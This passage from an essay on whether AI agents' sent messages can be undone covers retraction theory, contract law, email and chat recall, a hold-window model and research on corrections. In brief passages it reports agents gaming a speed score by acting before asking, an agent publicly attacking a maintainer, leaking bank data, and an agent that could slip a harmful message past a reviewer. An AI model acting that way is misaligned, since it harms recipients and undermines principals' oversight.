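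The client could easily take the £5,400 on the invoice as a sign that prices have gone up and hire somebody cheaper that afternoon. The corrected invoice would then be accurate, but the work would still be lost, because no tool that the agent controls can reverse the client's decision. For such cases Trofimov and Novikov recommend prevention by controlling whether and when outsiders can see the effect.

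A correction can also do harm. If the email service stops responding while the agent is sending the invoice, the agent won't know whether the invoice went out. If it then sends a correction, the client may receive an apology for an invoice that never arrived. Trofimov and Novikov describe the same mistake with an unneeded refund and call it an orphaned compensation. The agent can avoid this by first checking whether the invoice was sent, for example by looking in the sent folder, but outside tools don't always allow such a check.

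Their catalogue includes one good argument for this view. An agent that negotiates for somebody can't learn how the other side will react until it makes an offer, so it can't hold back every message until the outcome is certain. Being able to compensate afterwards is sometimes the best safety available. A person could approve each offer before it goes out, but they wouldn't know the reaction either.

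### What speech can cancel

The invoice is fairly easy to correct because the important part was the demand for payment, which the sender can change by sending another message. Philosophers of language, following J. L. Austin, distinguish the words a speaker utters, what the speaker does by uttering them, and the effect on the listener. Someone who tells a worried friend "I will help you" has uttered some words, made a promise, and perhaps relieved the friend. The promise exists because of shared rules about what such words commit people to, while the relief is an ordinary effect of hearing them.

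Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, a chapter on how people take back what they have said, distinguishes three ways of doing it:

- **Annulment** declares that the act never took effect, as when it turns out that a fake priest conducted a wedding.
- **Retraction** cancels an act that did take effect. Al Gore conceded the US presidential election to George W. Bush in November 2000 and then took the concession back.
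- **Amendment** adjusts an act and leaves it in place. A witness who says that someone "clung on to me", and then changes this to "collapsed on me", has amended the testimony.

The corrected invoice is an amendment because the client still owes money, just a different amount. Calling off the sale of Matt Robb's keyboard would be a retraction.

In Caponetto's account, retraction is "retrospective" but "not retroactive". It ends a commitment from then on, but the commitment was real until that point. It also cancels only what the words did by rule, such as creating a duty or giving someone a right to complain. If the words made somebody angry, a retraction may help, but it doesn't cancel the anger. Caponetto's example is a boss who orders an employee to copy out many documents by hand and cancels the order when the employee has almost finished. The cancellation ends the employee's duty but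 doesn't restore the day spent copying.

This explains fairly well why a retraction can undo some of the four things a message changes more easily than others. A commitment exists by rule, so speech can cancel it. Trust and knowledge of a private fact are in the hearer's mind, so a retraction doesn't automatically change them. False beliefs are in between, because a retraction withdraws the speaker's backing for a claim, but experiments are needed to find out whether the hearer then stops believing it.

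Caponetto adds that people can retract only their own speech acts, so a retraction involves admitting authorship. A principal who writes "I take that back" about an agent's message has accepted it as their own. A principal who instead says that the agent had no authority to send it is attempting an annulment, which is a different claim and may be harder to establish. Caponetto also holds that some retractions need the audience to accept them, so an agent can't always complete one alone. *Nevermind* (2024), another philosophical account, treats every retraction as a proposal that the hearer can reject.

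### Withdrawing an offer

Contract law has precise rules for withdrawing an offer. In English law and systems descended from it, a person who makes an offer can generally withdraw it until the other side accepts, but the withdrawal counts only once it reaches the other side. In *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* (1880), a firm in Cardiff posted an offer of tinplate to a firm in New York on 1 October and posted a withdrawal on 8 October. The offer arrived on 11 October, and the New York firm accepted by telegram the same day. The withdrawal arrived on 20 October. The court held that there was a contract, although the sellers had changed their minds before the buyers read the offer.

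This partly supports the view that messages are compensable. If an agent offers to sell a keyboard for too little, it can withdraw the offer five minutes later, and the seller owes nothing if the buyer hasn't yet accepted. But the time available to withdraw depends on the buyer. A busy person may take a day to accept, while an agent acting for the buyer could accept in seconds.

The rule also determines only what the parties owe each other. If a supplier starts buying materials before accepting the offer, and the customer then withdraws it, the supplier will often bear the cost. The customer's agent could still record the episode as fully compensated. Whether that is right depends on whose losses count, and a definition based only on what the principal accepts will tend to leave out the supplier's.

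### The chatbot and the other page

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that having the right information somewhere else can do little to correct a wrong message. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page on the site, which correctly stated that the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and claimed the reduction, but the airline refused.

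Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the other page. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part over another. It ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

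In Caponetto's terms, the airline tried something like an annulment and failed. The correct page didn't work as an amendment either, because it contained no notice to Moffatt that the chatbot's answer was wrong. A principal who updates a web page or a shared calendar after an agent's mistake may be in a similar position. The principal has to send the correction to the person who received the error, ideally before that person spends money.

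The case doesn't refute the view, though, because a tribunal worked out what the error cost and the payment made up for most of the harm. A small false statement about money is close to an ideal example of a message whose harm can be compensated. But the airline couldn't treat the harm as already compensated on the grounds that the correct information was available elsewhere.

### How developers' rule books grade messages

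OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version mentions, in its definition of a tool, side effects that are "difficult or impossible to reverse", and gives sending an email and deleting a file as the examples. This groups email with deletion, as the strict view does. But the *Model Spec* then only asks the model to take extra care, which leaves plenty of room to consider the stakes.

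OpenAI also considers a message's content. Its examples of mistakes in carrying out a task include giving the wrong dosage for a medicine and sharing inaccurate, damaging information about a person that social media might amplify. Both would be messages, and they are serious because of what they contain and how far they could spread. To limit such harm, OpenAI wants the model to control side effects, express uncertainty, stay within bounds, and ask questions when an action depends heavily on a guess about what the user meant.

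*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to guide its Claude models, relies less on fixed categories. In it, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. They also treat excessive caution as a real harm and write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". An agent that asked for approval before sending every routine message, such as "Thanks, see you Thursday", would be hard to reconcile with that position.

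According to the document, firm rules make most sense when errors would be very serious, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would reward people for manipulating the model. A wrong invoice to a regular client doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions. An email that sends private records to a stranger could meet all three, since the harm may be permanent, the model may fail to identify the records as private, and an attacker may have planted the request. So the document gives a fairly good reason for a strict rule about disclosure, even though it generally prefers judgement.

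### Two posts, six days apart

Engineers who deploy agents have to decide how reversible each tool's actions are, and they don't agree. On 17 May 2026, tianpan.co's *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* sorted actions into four tiers. A refundable charge is "compensable". A sent email or a posted message is in the next tier up, "observable and irreversible", because the sender can correct it but can't change the fact that somebody saw it. The top tier is for catastrophes such as deleting the only copy of a company's data.

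*When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission*, published on the same site (tianpan.co) on 23 May, uses three tiers and reaches a different answer. It classes an internal Slack message as "reversible with effort", on the grounds that the recipient can disregard it. It classes a message to a customer or partner as irreversible, along with anything that pages a person, since nobody can take back a call to a director's phone at eleven at night.

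The change is sensible in a way, because colleagues forgive more than customers do and are easier to reach with a correction. But it depends on colleagues being people who "can disregard" a bad message. They can disregard a mistaken reminder about a meeting, but probably not Shane Mac's bank balances. The audience is a useful guide to how much harm a false or annoying message will do, but a much worse guide when the message reveals private facts.

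A May post on tianpan.co raises a problem for this view. It describes a customer-service agent whose developers score it on how fast it resolves cases. Asking permission slows the agent down, and the harm from a wrong action shows up later, where the score doesn't record it. The agent learns to act first and apologise afterwards, although no engineer chose that policy. The post offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible. If developers label messages as compensable but don't count the compensation against the agent's score, the agent will probably send many messages that need compensation.

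### Who works out the stakes?

Judging a message by its stakes requires a judge, and supporters of the strict view object that an agent may misjudge its own messages.

The best reply is probably that the agent needn't rate the stakes itself. A principal can decide in advance which messages would do little harm if wrong, and an ordinary program can check for them. For the invoices, the rule might let the agent send without asking if the address is already on that client's record, the total is under £6,000 and the text comes from a fixed template. Each condition limits one way a correction could fail. The address check makes it unlikely that a stranger learns the client's business, the cap limits what a refund could cost, and the template stops the agent from adding a promise or a remark about another client. This rule would have let the incorrect £5,400 invoice go out, but a second email would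 have fixed it.

This works for messages that look alike. It would not have let through Mac's "monthly financial audit", which an agent wrote freely from bank records. But people mostly want free text from an agent that answers their email, and a program can't use a template or spending cap to detect whether a friendly reply to a client reveals something the client shouldn't know.

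## The view that messages can be kept retractable by delaying or recalling them

A friendly reply that reveals too much to a client does no harm while it is still in a drafts folder. Some people therefore want software to hold each message for a while, or to recall it before anyone reads it. The agent then wouldn't have to be a good judge of its own writing, and fewer mistakes would need repairing.

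A delay holds a message before delivery on machines that the sender or the sender's email company controls, while recalling a delivered message works only if the recipient's service cooperates.

### Turning "send" into "propose to send"

miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, makes the case at length. An API is the interface through which one program uses another, such as Gmail or Slack. miclchen would put a layer of software between the agent and every API. When the agent tries to send an email, the layer saves a draft. A Slack post goes into a queue, and a calendar event goes in as tentative. A person, or another AI, later reviews the whole batch. The agent could read things freely, but purchases, permanent deletions and messages to anyone outside the organisation would need explicit approval.

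In miclchen's example, a recruiting agent drafts eight replies to candidates, proposes three interviews, updates five candidates' records and writes a Slack summary for the hiring manager. These 17 actions wait in a queue for a reviewer, who miclchen estimates could skim them in three to five minutes. The example departs slightly from the rules, because candidates are outsiders and replies to them should have needed explicit approval. This makes little difference, since queued actions also need approval before they go out.

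The more important difference is that an unreviewed draft stays a draft, while a message in a hold window goes out when the time is up unless someone stops it. A review queue is an approval gate that works in batches, and it takes the usual effort of human review. A hold window takes much less effort, but it doesn't protect a principal who isn't paying attention.

Drafts also make it easy to change one's mind. If the £5,400 invoice is still in the queue when the principal writes that the price should be £4,500, the agent can correct the figure before the client sees it. The results of Zhai and colleagues suggest that correcting the draft is better than sending a correction afterwards.

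### Holding a message until the job is done

Holding a message can lead to errors in the agent's later messages. If the agent treats a held email to a candidate as sent, it may write a follow-up that mentions the first email, and the candidate may get the follow-up first. miclchen considers telling the agent that the message is pending, or letting it work in a simulation where the message has been sent, and sees problems with both.

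*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that notifies the agent when it holds a message. The software handles the bookings for a trip much as a saga would, making them immediately and cancelling them if one falls through. But when the agent tries to send the confirmation email, the software holds the email and replies that it is queued. It sends the email if the bookings succeed and discards it otherwise.

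In tests, Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. This result depends on someone having correctly labelled email as irreversible beforehand. Mohammadi and colleagues also leave checking a message's meaning to other software, though they provide a place to plug in such a check just before release. Without one, an email about a successful booking could still go to the wrong person.

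*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on where the information came from. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack post for the engineers on call. Each step looks reasonable on its own. Cordon holds the post in an "effect outbox", traces it back to the logs and checks whether information from them may go to that channel. In tests, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before anything got out, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. A check like this could also have kept Shane Mac's bank balances out of Slack, if someone had first set a rule against sending bank data there.

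Chen and colleagues also report that agents finished their tasks faster with Cordon than without it, but they leave out the time spent waiting for a person's approval. For a message, that wait could easily be most of the delay.

An outbox works well for messages sent at the end of a job, such as a confirmation, but much less well for conversation. An agent selling a keyboard and haggling over the price can't hold all its messages until the job is done, because it needs the buyer's answer to the first before it can write the second. Each message would have to be a separate transaction, and the system would have much less evidence to check before releasing it. Once a message is sent, Cordon can record it and help with compensation, but can't roll it back.

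### Undo Send

Gmail's Undo Send holds an email briefly before sending it, rather than recalling it afterward. Levine (2023) explains in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* that the user has five seconds by default to click "Undo", which returns the email to a draft, and can extend this to 10, 20 or 30 seconds. In *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, the University of Michigan warns its Gmail users that they have no other way to recall an email after that. Microsoft offers a similar delay of 5 or 10 seconds for personal Outlook.com accounts, which have no recall feature.

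A thirty-second delay helps a person who presses Send and then notices the wrong name in the address line. When an agent sends the email, nobody may be at the screen. The "Undo" button appears in a Gmail window that the principal may not have open, and an email sent through a tool call may not be delayed at all.

The short window also makes price a poor guide to what an agent can safely do alone. TinyFish's *What Rollback Doesn't Return*, a newsletter about delegating work to agents, compares a $4,000 hotel booking with free cancellation to a $4 automated reply sent to the wrong vendor, which is harder to undo.

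### Outlook's recall

Microsoft's recall feature for work and school accounts goes further by deleting email that has already arrived. The classic version worked only if the recipient had Outlook for Windows open, and it could delete only unread messages in the inbox. The current version works directly on mailboxes in Microsoft's cloud. It can delete a message from most folders, whichever email program the recipient uses, and it keeps trying for up to 24 hours if a mailbox is unavailable. By default, senders can recall messages up to a year old, but administrators can set any limit from five minutes to ten years (Microsoft, *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates*, 2024).

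Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether a message can be recalled after it has been read. The help page for ordinary users limits recall to messages the recipient hasn't opened. *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, Microsoft's page for administrators, describes a setting, on by default, that allows read messages to be recalled. It also identifies the recall box in Outlook, which mentions only unread messages, as out of date. The administrators' page is probably right, since it corrects the older wording.

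Figures on how often recall succeeds are scarce. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives a success rate of over 90% for the new version. It gives two figures for the classic version, 40% in a table and about 50% in the text. Microsoft took the results for the new version from its own employees recalling email within the company. "Success" means that the software deleted the message from the mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) points out that the recipient may have read or printed it first. The share of mistaken messages that nobody saw could therefore be much lower than 90%.

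Recall also can't delete copies that the recipient or an inbox rule has forwarded. If a mailbox is on legal hold, lawyers searching it can still find the recalled message.

Until recently, senders could recall messages only within their own organisation. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced recall between organisations that both use Microsoft 365, and by 18 August Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026) listed the feature as rolling out. It is off by default, and the receiving organisation has to switch it on and add the sender's organisation to a list. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) describes the feature as mainly useful for retrieving confidential information from trusted partners, and notes that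 senders still cannot recall email sent to Gmail or Proton addresses.

So recall works best for messages sent to colleagues and trusted partners, who would often have agreed to delete them if asked. It is least likely to work when the agent uses the wrong address and the message goes to a stranger.

### Deleting for everyone

Chat services have an easier job, because one company usually runs the whole system.

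| Service | Time limit for the sender | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, "unsend" | 15 seconds, on desktop only | Notifications that colleagues have already seen |
| Slack, "delete" | None by default, though owners can restrict who may delete | The same |
| iMessage | 2 minutes | A note to both people, and the message itself on older systems |
| WhatsApp | 2 days | A note to the recipient, and any backups or screenshots |

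Slack's *Edit or delete messages* adds that users can unsend a message only before they leave the conversation, so this tool is also for people who have just typed something. Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone* states that withdrawing an iMessage leaves the note "You unsent a message". Editing hides even less, because Apple's *How to edit messages on your iPhone* explains that the recipient can tap "Edited" to see earlier versions.

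WhatsApp gave users seven minutes to delete a message for everyone when it introduced the feature in 2017. It announced an extension to 68 minutes and 16 seconds in 2018, and the consumer group Which? now gives the limit as two days. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) found the same limit for WhatsApp and a limit of 24 hours for the messaging app Signal. But most people read a WhatsApp message long before two days are up. According to The Independent's *WhatsApp Delete for Everyone will not always actually unsend your messages*, WhatsApp warned at the launch that the recipient might see a message before it was deleted, and that the sender would not be told if the deletion failed.

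Notifications make this worse, since a phone can show the start of a message on its locked screen within seconds. The security company Bitdefender lists notifications among the places where a deleted WhatsApp message can survive. Zulip's *Edit or delete a message* warns that the workplace chat service may have sent a message out by email or mobile notification even if nobody was online. It advises anyone who posts a password by accident to change it, whether or not they delete the message. Other information, such as a home address, is harder to change.

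### A race between noticing and reading

WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, gives senders two minutes to recall a text. According to GMT8 Press, the WeChat team chose that limit because the recipient probably hasn't finished reading by then. Recall only helps if somebody on the sender's side notices the mistake before the recipient reads the text. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a hold window helps.

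Suppose a message is held for h hours before delivery. Somebody notices the mistake an average of 1/m hours after the agent's command to send, and the recipient reads the message an average of 1/r hours after delivery. Assume these two times are independent and exponentially distributed, so the chance of noticing (or reading) in the next minute is the same however long it has already taken. Assume also that the principal can cancel the message during the hold, and that recall always works until the recipient reads it.

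The principal is then too late only if both of these happen:

1. Nobody notices during the hold. The probability of this is e^(−mh).
2. After delivery, the recipient reads the message before anybody notices. With exponential times, the earlier waiting makes no difference, so the probability is r/(r + m).

Multiplying the two gives the share of mistakes missed. The rest are caught in time:

share caught = 1 − e^(−mh) × r/(r + m)

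As a made-up example, say the recipient reads the message after 30 minutes on average and somebody notices after 4 hours on average. Then r = 2 and m = 0.25 per hour, and r/(r + m) = 2/2.25, or about 0.889. The last column below shows the share caught if recall is impossible, as with most email to outsiders. Only the hold counts in that case, so the share is 1 − e^(−mh).

| Hold window | Caught, with perfect recall until reading | Caught, with no recall |
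|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 0% |
| 30 seconds | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 31% | 22% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 96% | 95% |

With these numbers, Gmail's longest delay catches almost no mistakes. Recall without a hold also helps little, because the recipient usually reads the message before it is recalled. A four-hour hold catches most mistakes, and adding perfect recall helps only a little more.

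Recall works less often as the audience grows. If ten people receive a message and each reads it after 30 minutes on average, independently of the others, the first reads it after about three minutes on average. With no hold, going from one reader to ten cuts the share of messages caught before anybody reads them from 11.1% to 1.2%. With a four-hour hold, the share falls only from 67% to 64%. This is a good reason to prefer a hold for posts in a busy Slack channel.

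### Somebody has to look

A hold can be much shorter if somebody is checking the messages. If a reviewer notices mistakes after five minutes on average, a 15-minute hold catches 95% of them without any recall. When noticing takes four hours on average, catching the same share requires a 12-hour hold. Arranging a quick check is probably more useful than continuing to lengthen the delay.

The model also overstates the benefit of holds in some ways. It assumes that somebody eventually notices every mistake. If nobody would ever notice half of them, every percentage in the table halves. It also treats noticing a mistake and reading the message as independent, although a principal often finds out about a mistake because the recipient writes back. In such cases the recipient has always read the message first, so recall is too late and a hold only delays the reply that reveals the mistake.

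However, the model understates how useful Undo Send is to people as they normally use it. Someone who types an email and presses Send may well notice a missing attachment within seconds, whereas the four-hour average is closer to what would be expected of a principal who checks on an agent a few times a day.

A second AI could review every message within seconds. But it would need to catch the first one's mistakes, and it may not know that the principal regards a particular fact as private. miclchen also worries that an agent trying to cause harm could submit many harmless messages until the reviewer gets used to approving them, then slip a harmful one into a large batch.

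Urgent messages are harder to delay. A four-hour hold would have stopped Muse's false "Yep, I'm here!" to the keyboard buyer, but it would also have made a true one useless. Delay can also make a correct message wrong, as when "I'm free until three" goes out at half past three.

miclchen suggests marking some tasks as time-sensitive and either reviewing them faster or giving the agent more freedom. Faster review keeps the protection, if a reviewer is available. More freedom removes it for messages that the agent has written in a hurry, to people who are likely to read them straight away. Somebody other than the agent should probably decide what counts as urgent, too.

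### What recipients make of a deleted message

A recall can also draw attention to the message. WhatsApp replaces a deleted message with the note "This message was deleted". When the feature came out, Price (2017), in *Now WhatsApp Allows You to Delete Messages*, wrote that recipients would know the sender had something to hide. Daily News (2025) described the note as sending the reader's curiosity "into overdrive". These are journalists' impressions, but they are plausible. A colleague who saw only the first line of Mac's post might have forgotten it if it had stayed up, but might start asking around after seeing it vanish.

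There is little research on this. In *User Perception and Expectations on Deleting Instant Messages*, Schnitzler, Utz and colleagues (2018) had 125 people in a university cafeteria send a message, delete it, and look at the recipient's phone. The result surprised 42 of them. Of the 31 explanations for this surprise that the researchers could classify, ten concerned the notice telling the recipient that a message had been deleted. So some senders don't expect the recipient to learn of a deletion, but the study didn't measure how recipients react.

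People notice deletions. In *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2020), 68% of 191 participants had noticed somebody else deleting a social media post. Among participants who had deleted their own posts, 35% knew of a time someone noticed. These figures are about posts rather than messages, and they don't show whether the deletion made anyone more interested in what the post said.

Outlook's recall originally deleted messages without notice, and Microsoft found that people who had already read a message were puzzled when it disappeared. Administrators can now have Outlook notify recipients of every recall, or only of recalls of messages they had read. Both options are off by default. The second seems the better choice, since it explains the disappearance to people who have read the message without alerting those who haven't.

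Recipients may also have a legitimate interest in keeping what they were sent. Schnitzler and colleagues found that 39 of their 125 participants wanted some limit on deletion. The most common suggestion, from 12 people, was to allow deletion only for unread messages.

This matters most when the message made a commitment. A principal whose agent has revealed something private would usually prefer a silent deletion, but silently deleting an offer may not withdraw it, because in English law the buyer generally has to receive the withdrawal. If the buyer read the offer before the email disappeared, the offer may well still be open. The principal would still have to write to the buyer to withdraw it, and the recall would have done little except remove the buyer's copy of the price.

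## Whether a correction removes a false belief

Suppose an agent emails a client, Dana, that an order is late because the courier, Marsh Freight, lost it. In fact the order never left the warehouse, where somebody had printed the wrong label. Dana reads the email before anyone can recall it, so the principal sends her a correction.

The view that a bad message can be put right depends heavily on how well this second email works. If Dana then thinks of Marsh Freight exactly as if the first email had never arrived, sending it was reversible, at least as far as beliefs are concerned. But Dana might remember the correction and still hesitate the next time Marsh Freight offers a quote. People who hold the strict view can point to that hesitation as an effect the correction didn't prevent.

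People go on using information in their reasoning after learning that it was false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have studied it since the 1980s, mostly with invented news stories.

### The warehouse fire

The best-known of these stories is about a fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow wrote the original version in 1988, and Johnson and Seifert adapted it for a series of experiments. Later researchers usually cite the series from a 1994 article. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) describes two of the experiments.

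Students read a booklet of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. A fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet. A police investigator then reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Other messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Near the end, some students read a second message in which the investigator reports that the closet was empty.

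The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Ten of its questions asked them to draw conclusions, for instance about what could have caused the explosions. Johnson and Seifert counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas. A student who had fully absorbed the correction should not have used these to explain anything, because they were never there.

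One experiment, with 81 students, compared four versions of the story:

| What the students read | Average number of answers relying on the paint and gas |
|---|---|
| The closet held paint and gas (no correction) | 4.32 |
| The closet held paint and gas; later, the closet was empty | 4.14 |
| The same correction, plus petrol-soaked rags that suggested arson | 2.60 |
| The closet was empty from the start, and the rags suggested arson | 2.10 |

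The plain correction did almost nothing, although 95% of the students who got it remembered it. Adding another cause, the rags, helped a great deal, even though only 75% of that group remembered the correction. But students who read about the rags still mentioned the paint or gas directly about as often as students who got no correction (3.25 times against 3.47), while students who were never told about the paint or gas hardly mentioned them.

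In the other experiment, some of the 61 students read about paint and gas cylinders only as goods on sale in a shop across the street. Most of them remembered this detail, but they rarely used it to explain the fire. Students who had read that the cylinders were in the closet, and then that they weren't, relied on them about three times as often (3.40 answers against 1.13). So people seem to keep relying on a false statement after it is corrected if it explains something. If the agent had wrongly told Dana that Marsh Freight's vans are green, a short correction would probably be enough. The claim that Marsh Freight lost the order is harder to correct, because it explains why the order is late.

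### Two baselines

These experiments use two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Readers who got no correction show how much the correction achieved, while readers who never saw the false claim show how much of its effect is left. Together they give a rough measure of success:

share removed = (uncorrected − corrected) / (uncorrected − never told)

For the plain correction, this is (4.32 − 4.14) / (4.32 − 2.10), or about 8%. For the correction with another cause, it is (4.32 − 2.60) / (4.32 − 2.10), or about 77%. The 8% is less reliable because the students who were never told about the paint had read about the rags, while the students who got the plain correction hadn't.

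A principal deciding whether to send a correction mainly needs to know how corrected readers' beliefs compare with those of uncorrected readers. Whether sending the message was reversible depends on how corrected readers compare with people who never saw it. Full reversal would require the correction to remove 100% of the message's effect on belief, but a message can still be compensable if a small effect remains.

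Many experiments include only one of the baselines. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) ran the warehouse story online with 78 people, all of whom read about the paint and gas. A plain correction and one that mentioned arson both clearly reduced how often people relied on the false cause, but the results were inconclusive about which worked better. A plain correction is therefore probably more effective than the 1993 figures suggest. Connor Desai and Reimers report that corrected readers in this research usually rely on the false claim more than people who never saw it. They rely on it less than uncorrected readers do, or in some experiments just as much.

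### Averages over many experiments

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show that corrections weaken false beliefs but usually don't remove them entirely. Estimates of how much remains vary a lot. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 people. It measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary, in which 0.8 counts as large. Corrections reduced belief by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but the false information's remaining effect was 0.75 to 1.06.

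Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a much smaller remaining effect. The correlation was −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant. The two averages differ so much that neither is much use for predicting what a particular client will believe after a particular email.

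Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent, when they fit the audience's view of the world, and when they come from the source of the false claim. They work less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people heard it several times before the correction, or when the correction came late.

Most of this is encouraging for somebody correcting an agent's email, because the agent usually makes the false claim once and the principal can reply from the same account soon afterwards. Credibility is the exception, because if the email went out under the principal's name, Dana probably trusted it as much as anything else the principal writes.

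Walter and Murphy's *How to Unring the Bell* found that false beliefs about politics and marketing are harder to correct than those about health. The meta-analysis *Fact-Checking* (2020) found that fact-checks improved political beliefs by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, and by less when they refuted only part of a claim.

Researchers still disagree about how well corrections of false scientific claims work on average. Chan and Albarracin found no reliable benefit from correcting science misinformation in a 2023 meta-analysis. Butler and colleagues disputed this in a 2025 comment, *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025) describes combining several kinds of research, including studies of debunking, persistent beliefs and continued influence. A pool that broad can easily mix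 experiments on whether a correction helped with experiments on whether the misinformation still had any effect afterward, which makes the average hard to interpret.

### Why a false claim lingers

There are two main, compatible explanations. According to the retrieval account, Dana's memory holds both the claim that Marsh Freight lost the order and the correction. Hearing "Marsh Freight" brings back the claim automatically, while recalling the correction takes some effort and sometimes fails.

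According to the updating account, the problem starts earlier. As people read about an event, they build a mental model of what happened and why. Removing a cause leaves a gap in the model, and many people prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct but incomplete one. On this account, Dana may never have properly removed the loss from the model.

In an early experiment, correcting a false message immediately was no better than correcting it later. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave some of their 64 students a false message about carelessly stored paint and gas, then corrected it either immediately or six messages later. Students who got the immediate correction gave an average of 4.0 answers that relied on the paint and gas, against 3.5 for the later correction and 1.3 for students who never heard of these materials. The students corrected immediately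 learned of the explosions, and other details that the paint and gas could explain, only after the correction. They had apparently used a cause they already knew to be false to explain what they learned afterwards.

That result fits either account, and later tests have supported both. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker, 2022) describes a brain-imaging study that favoured updating and a follow-up that favoured retrieval. In the paper's first experiment, 112 students read a false claim and its correction either in one room or in two different rooms. People tend to remember what happens in a new place as a separate event, so changing rooms should have made it harder to fit the correction into the original story, but it made no difference. In a second experiment, with virtual rooms, the change reduced the influence of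 the false claim, the opposite of what the updating account predicts.

An experiment published in September 2026 more directly supports updating. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) gave 435 people a story about a waterworks that shuts down because the river is full of dead fish. One character blames a drug company for dumping chemicals, and another later says there is no evidence of this. Each character was either a journalist with a good record or a blogger with a bad one. Half of the readers learned about the speaker just before each statement. The others learned about the speaker only after they had read the statement and answered questions about what they thought was going on.

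All the readers knew how reliable both people were well before the final test, which came after a 45-minute break. If continued influence arose only when people retrieve information, this knowledge should have affected everyone's answers. But it made a detectable difference only for the readers who had it from the start. They relied more on the accusation if the journalist made it, and less if the journalist withdrew it.

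Hey and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone can't explain continued influence, but their results don't fully fit the updating account either. Among readers who knew the sources in advance, the first understanding of the story still directly affected the final answers, alongside the corrected one. The correction seems to have added a new version of events without deleting the old one. The experiment used only one story and needs repeating, but the result is a good reason to doubt that a correction returns readers to the state they were in before the error.

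It may also matter for how principals disclose that an agent wrote a message. Readers who knew nothing about the accuser believed the accusation about as readily as readers who knew it came from the good journalist. If Dana learns only afterwards that an AI agent wrote the email about Marsh Freight, the disclosure may come too late to weaken the email's effect.

### False accusations

Dana's email accuses a company, but an agent can also accuse a person, as MJ Rathbun did when it publicly attacked the matplotlib maintainer. Corrections may work better when the accusation is against a person, although the evidence is mixed.

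*Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about somebody called John. Most were about dull things, such as John singing in the car, but one was an accusation, and for some participants a later statement retracted it. Participants then rated how likeable John was and answered seven questions that measured how much they relied on the accusation, on a scale from 0 to 7. The table gives the difference from a group that never saw the accusation.

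| Accusation | Effect without a retraction | Effect left after a retraction | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with a friend's wife | 3.69 | 0.23 | 94% |
| Kicked the family dog in the head | 4.22 | 0.49 | 88% |
| Cut down the neighbours' tree | 3.74 | 0.02 | 99% |

After correction, only the accusation about the dog still had an effect that was clearly more than chance. It also left John slightly less likeable. These results are much better than those for the warehouse fire, but they don't prove that no effect remained in the other two cases. Mickelberg and colleagues also tested for that, got inconclusive results, and suggest that the true effect may be too small for experiments of this size to detect reliably.

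It isn't clear why the dog was different. Participants had read that John took the dog to the vet with a head injury, and the retraction left that injury without a cause, much as the empty closet left the explosions unexplained. But the retraction about the tree worked almost perfectly, even though participants had read that the tree was gone and that John now had a nice view of the river, which the retraction also left unexplained.

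A false claim may keep affecting people's attitudes after a correction if it fits what they already suspected. Mickelberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Thorson, who called attitudes that outlast a corrected belief "belief echoes". Participants read that a political candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon, and then read a correction. They still rated the candidate lower than people who had never heard the allegation did, but only when the candidate belonged to the other party. In a separate study, a wrong diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to lower people's opinion of a patient after a clear retraction. Both false claims matched something many people were already inclined to think.

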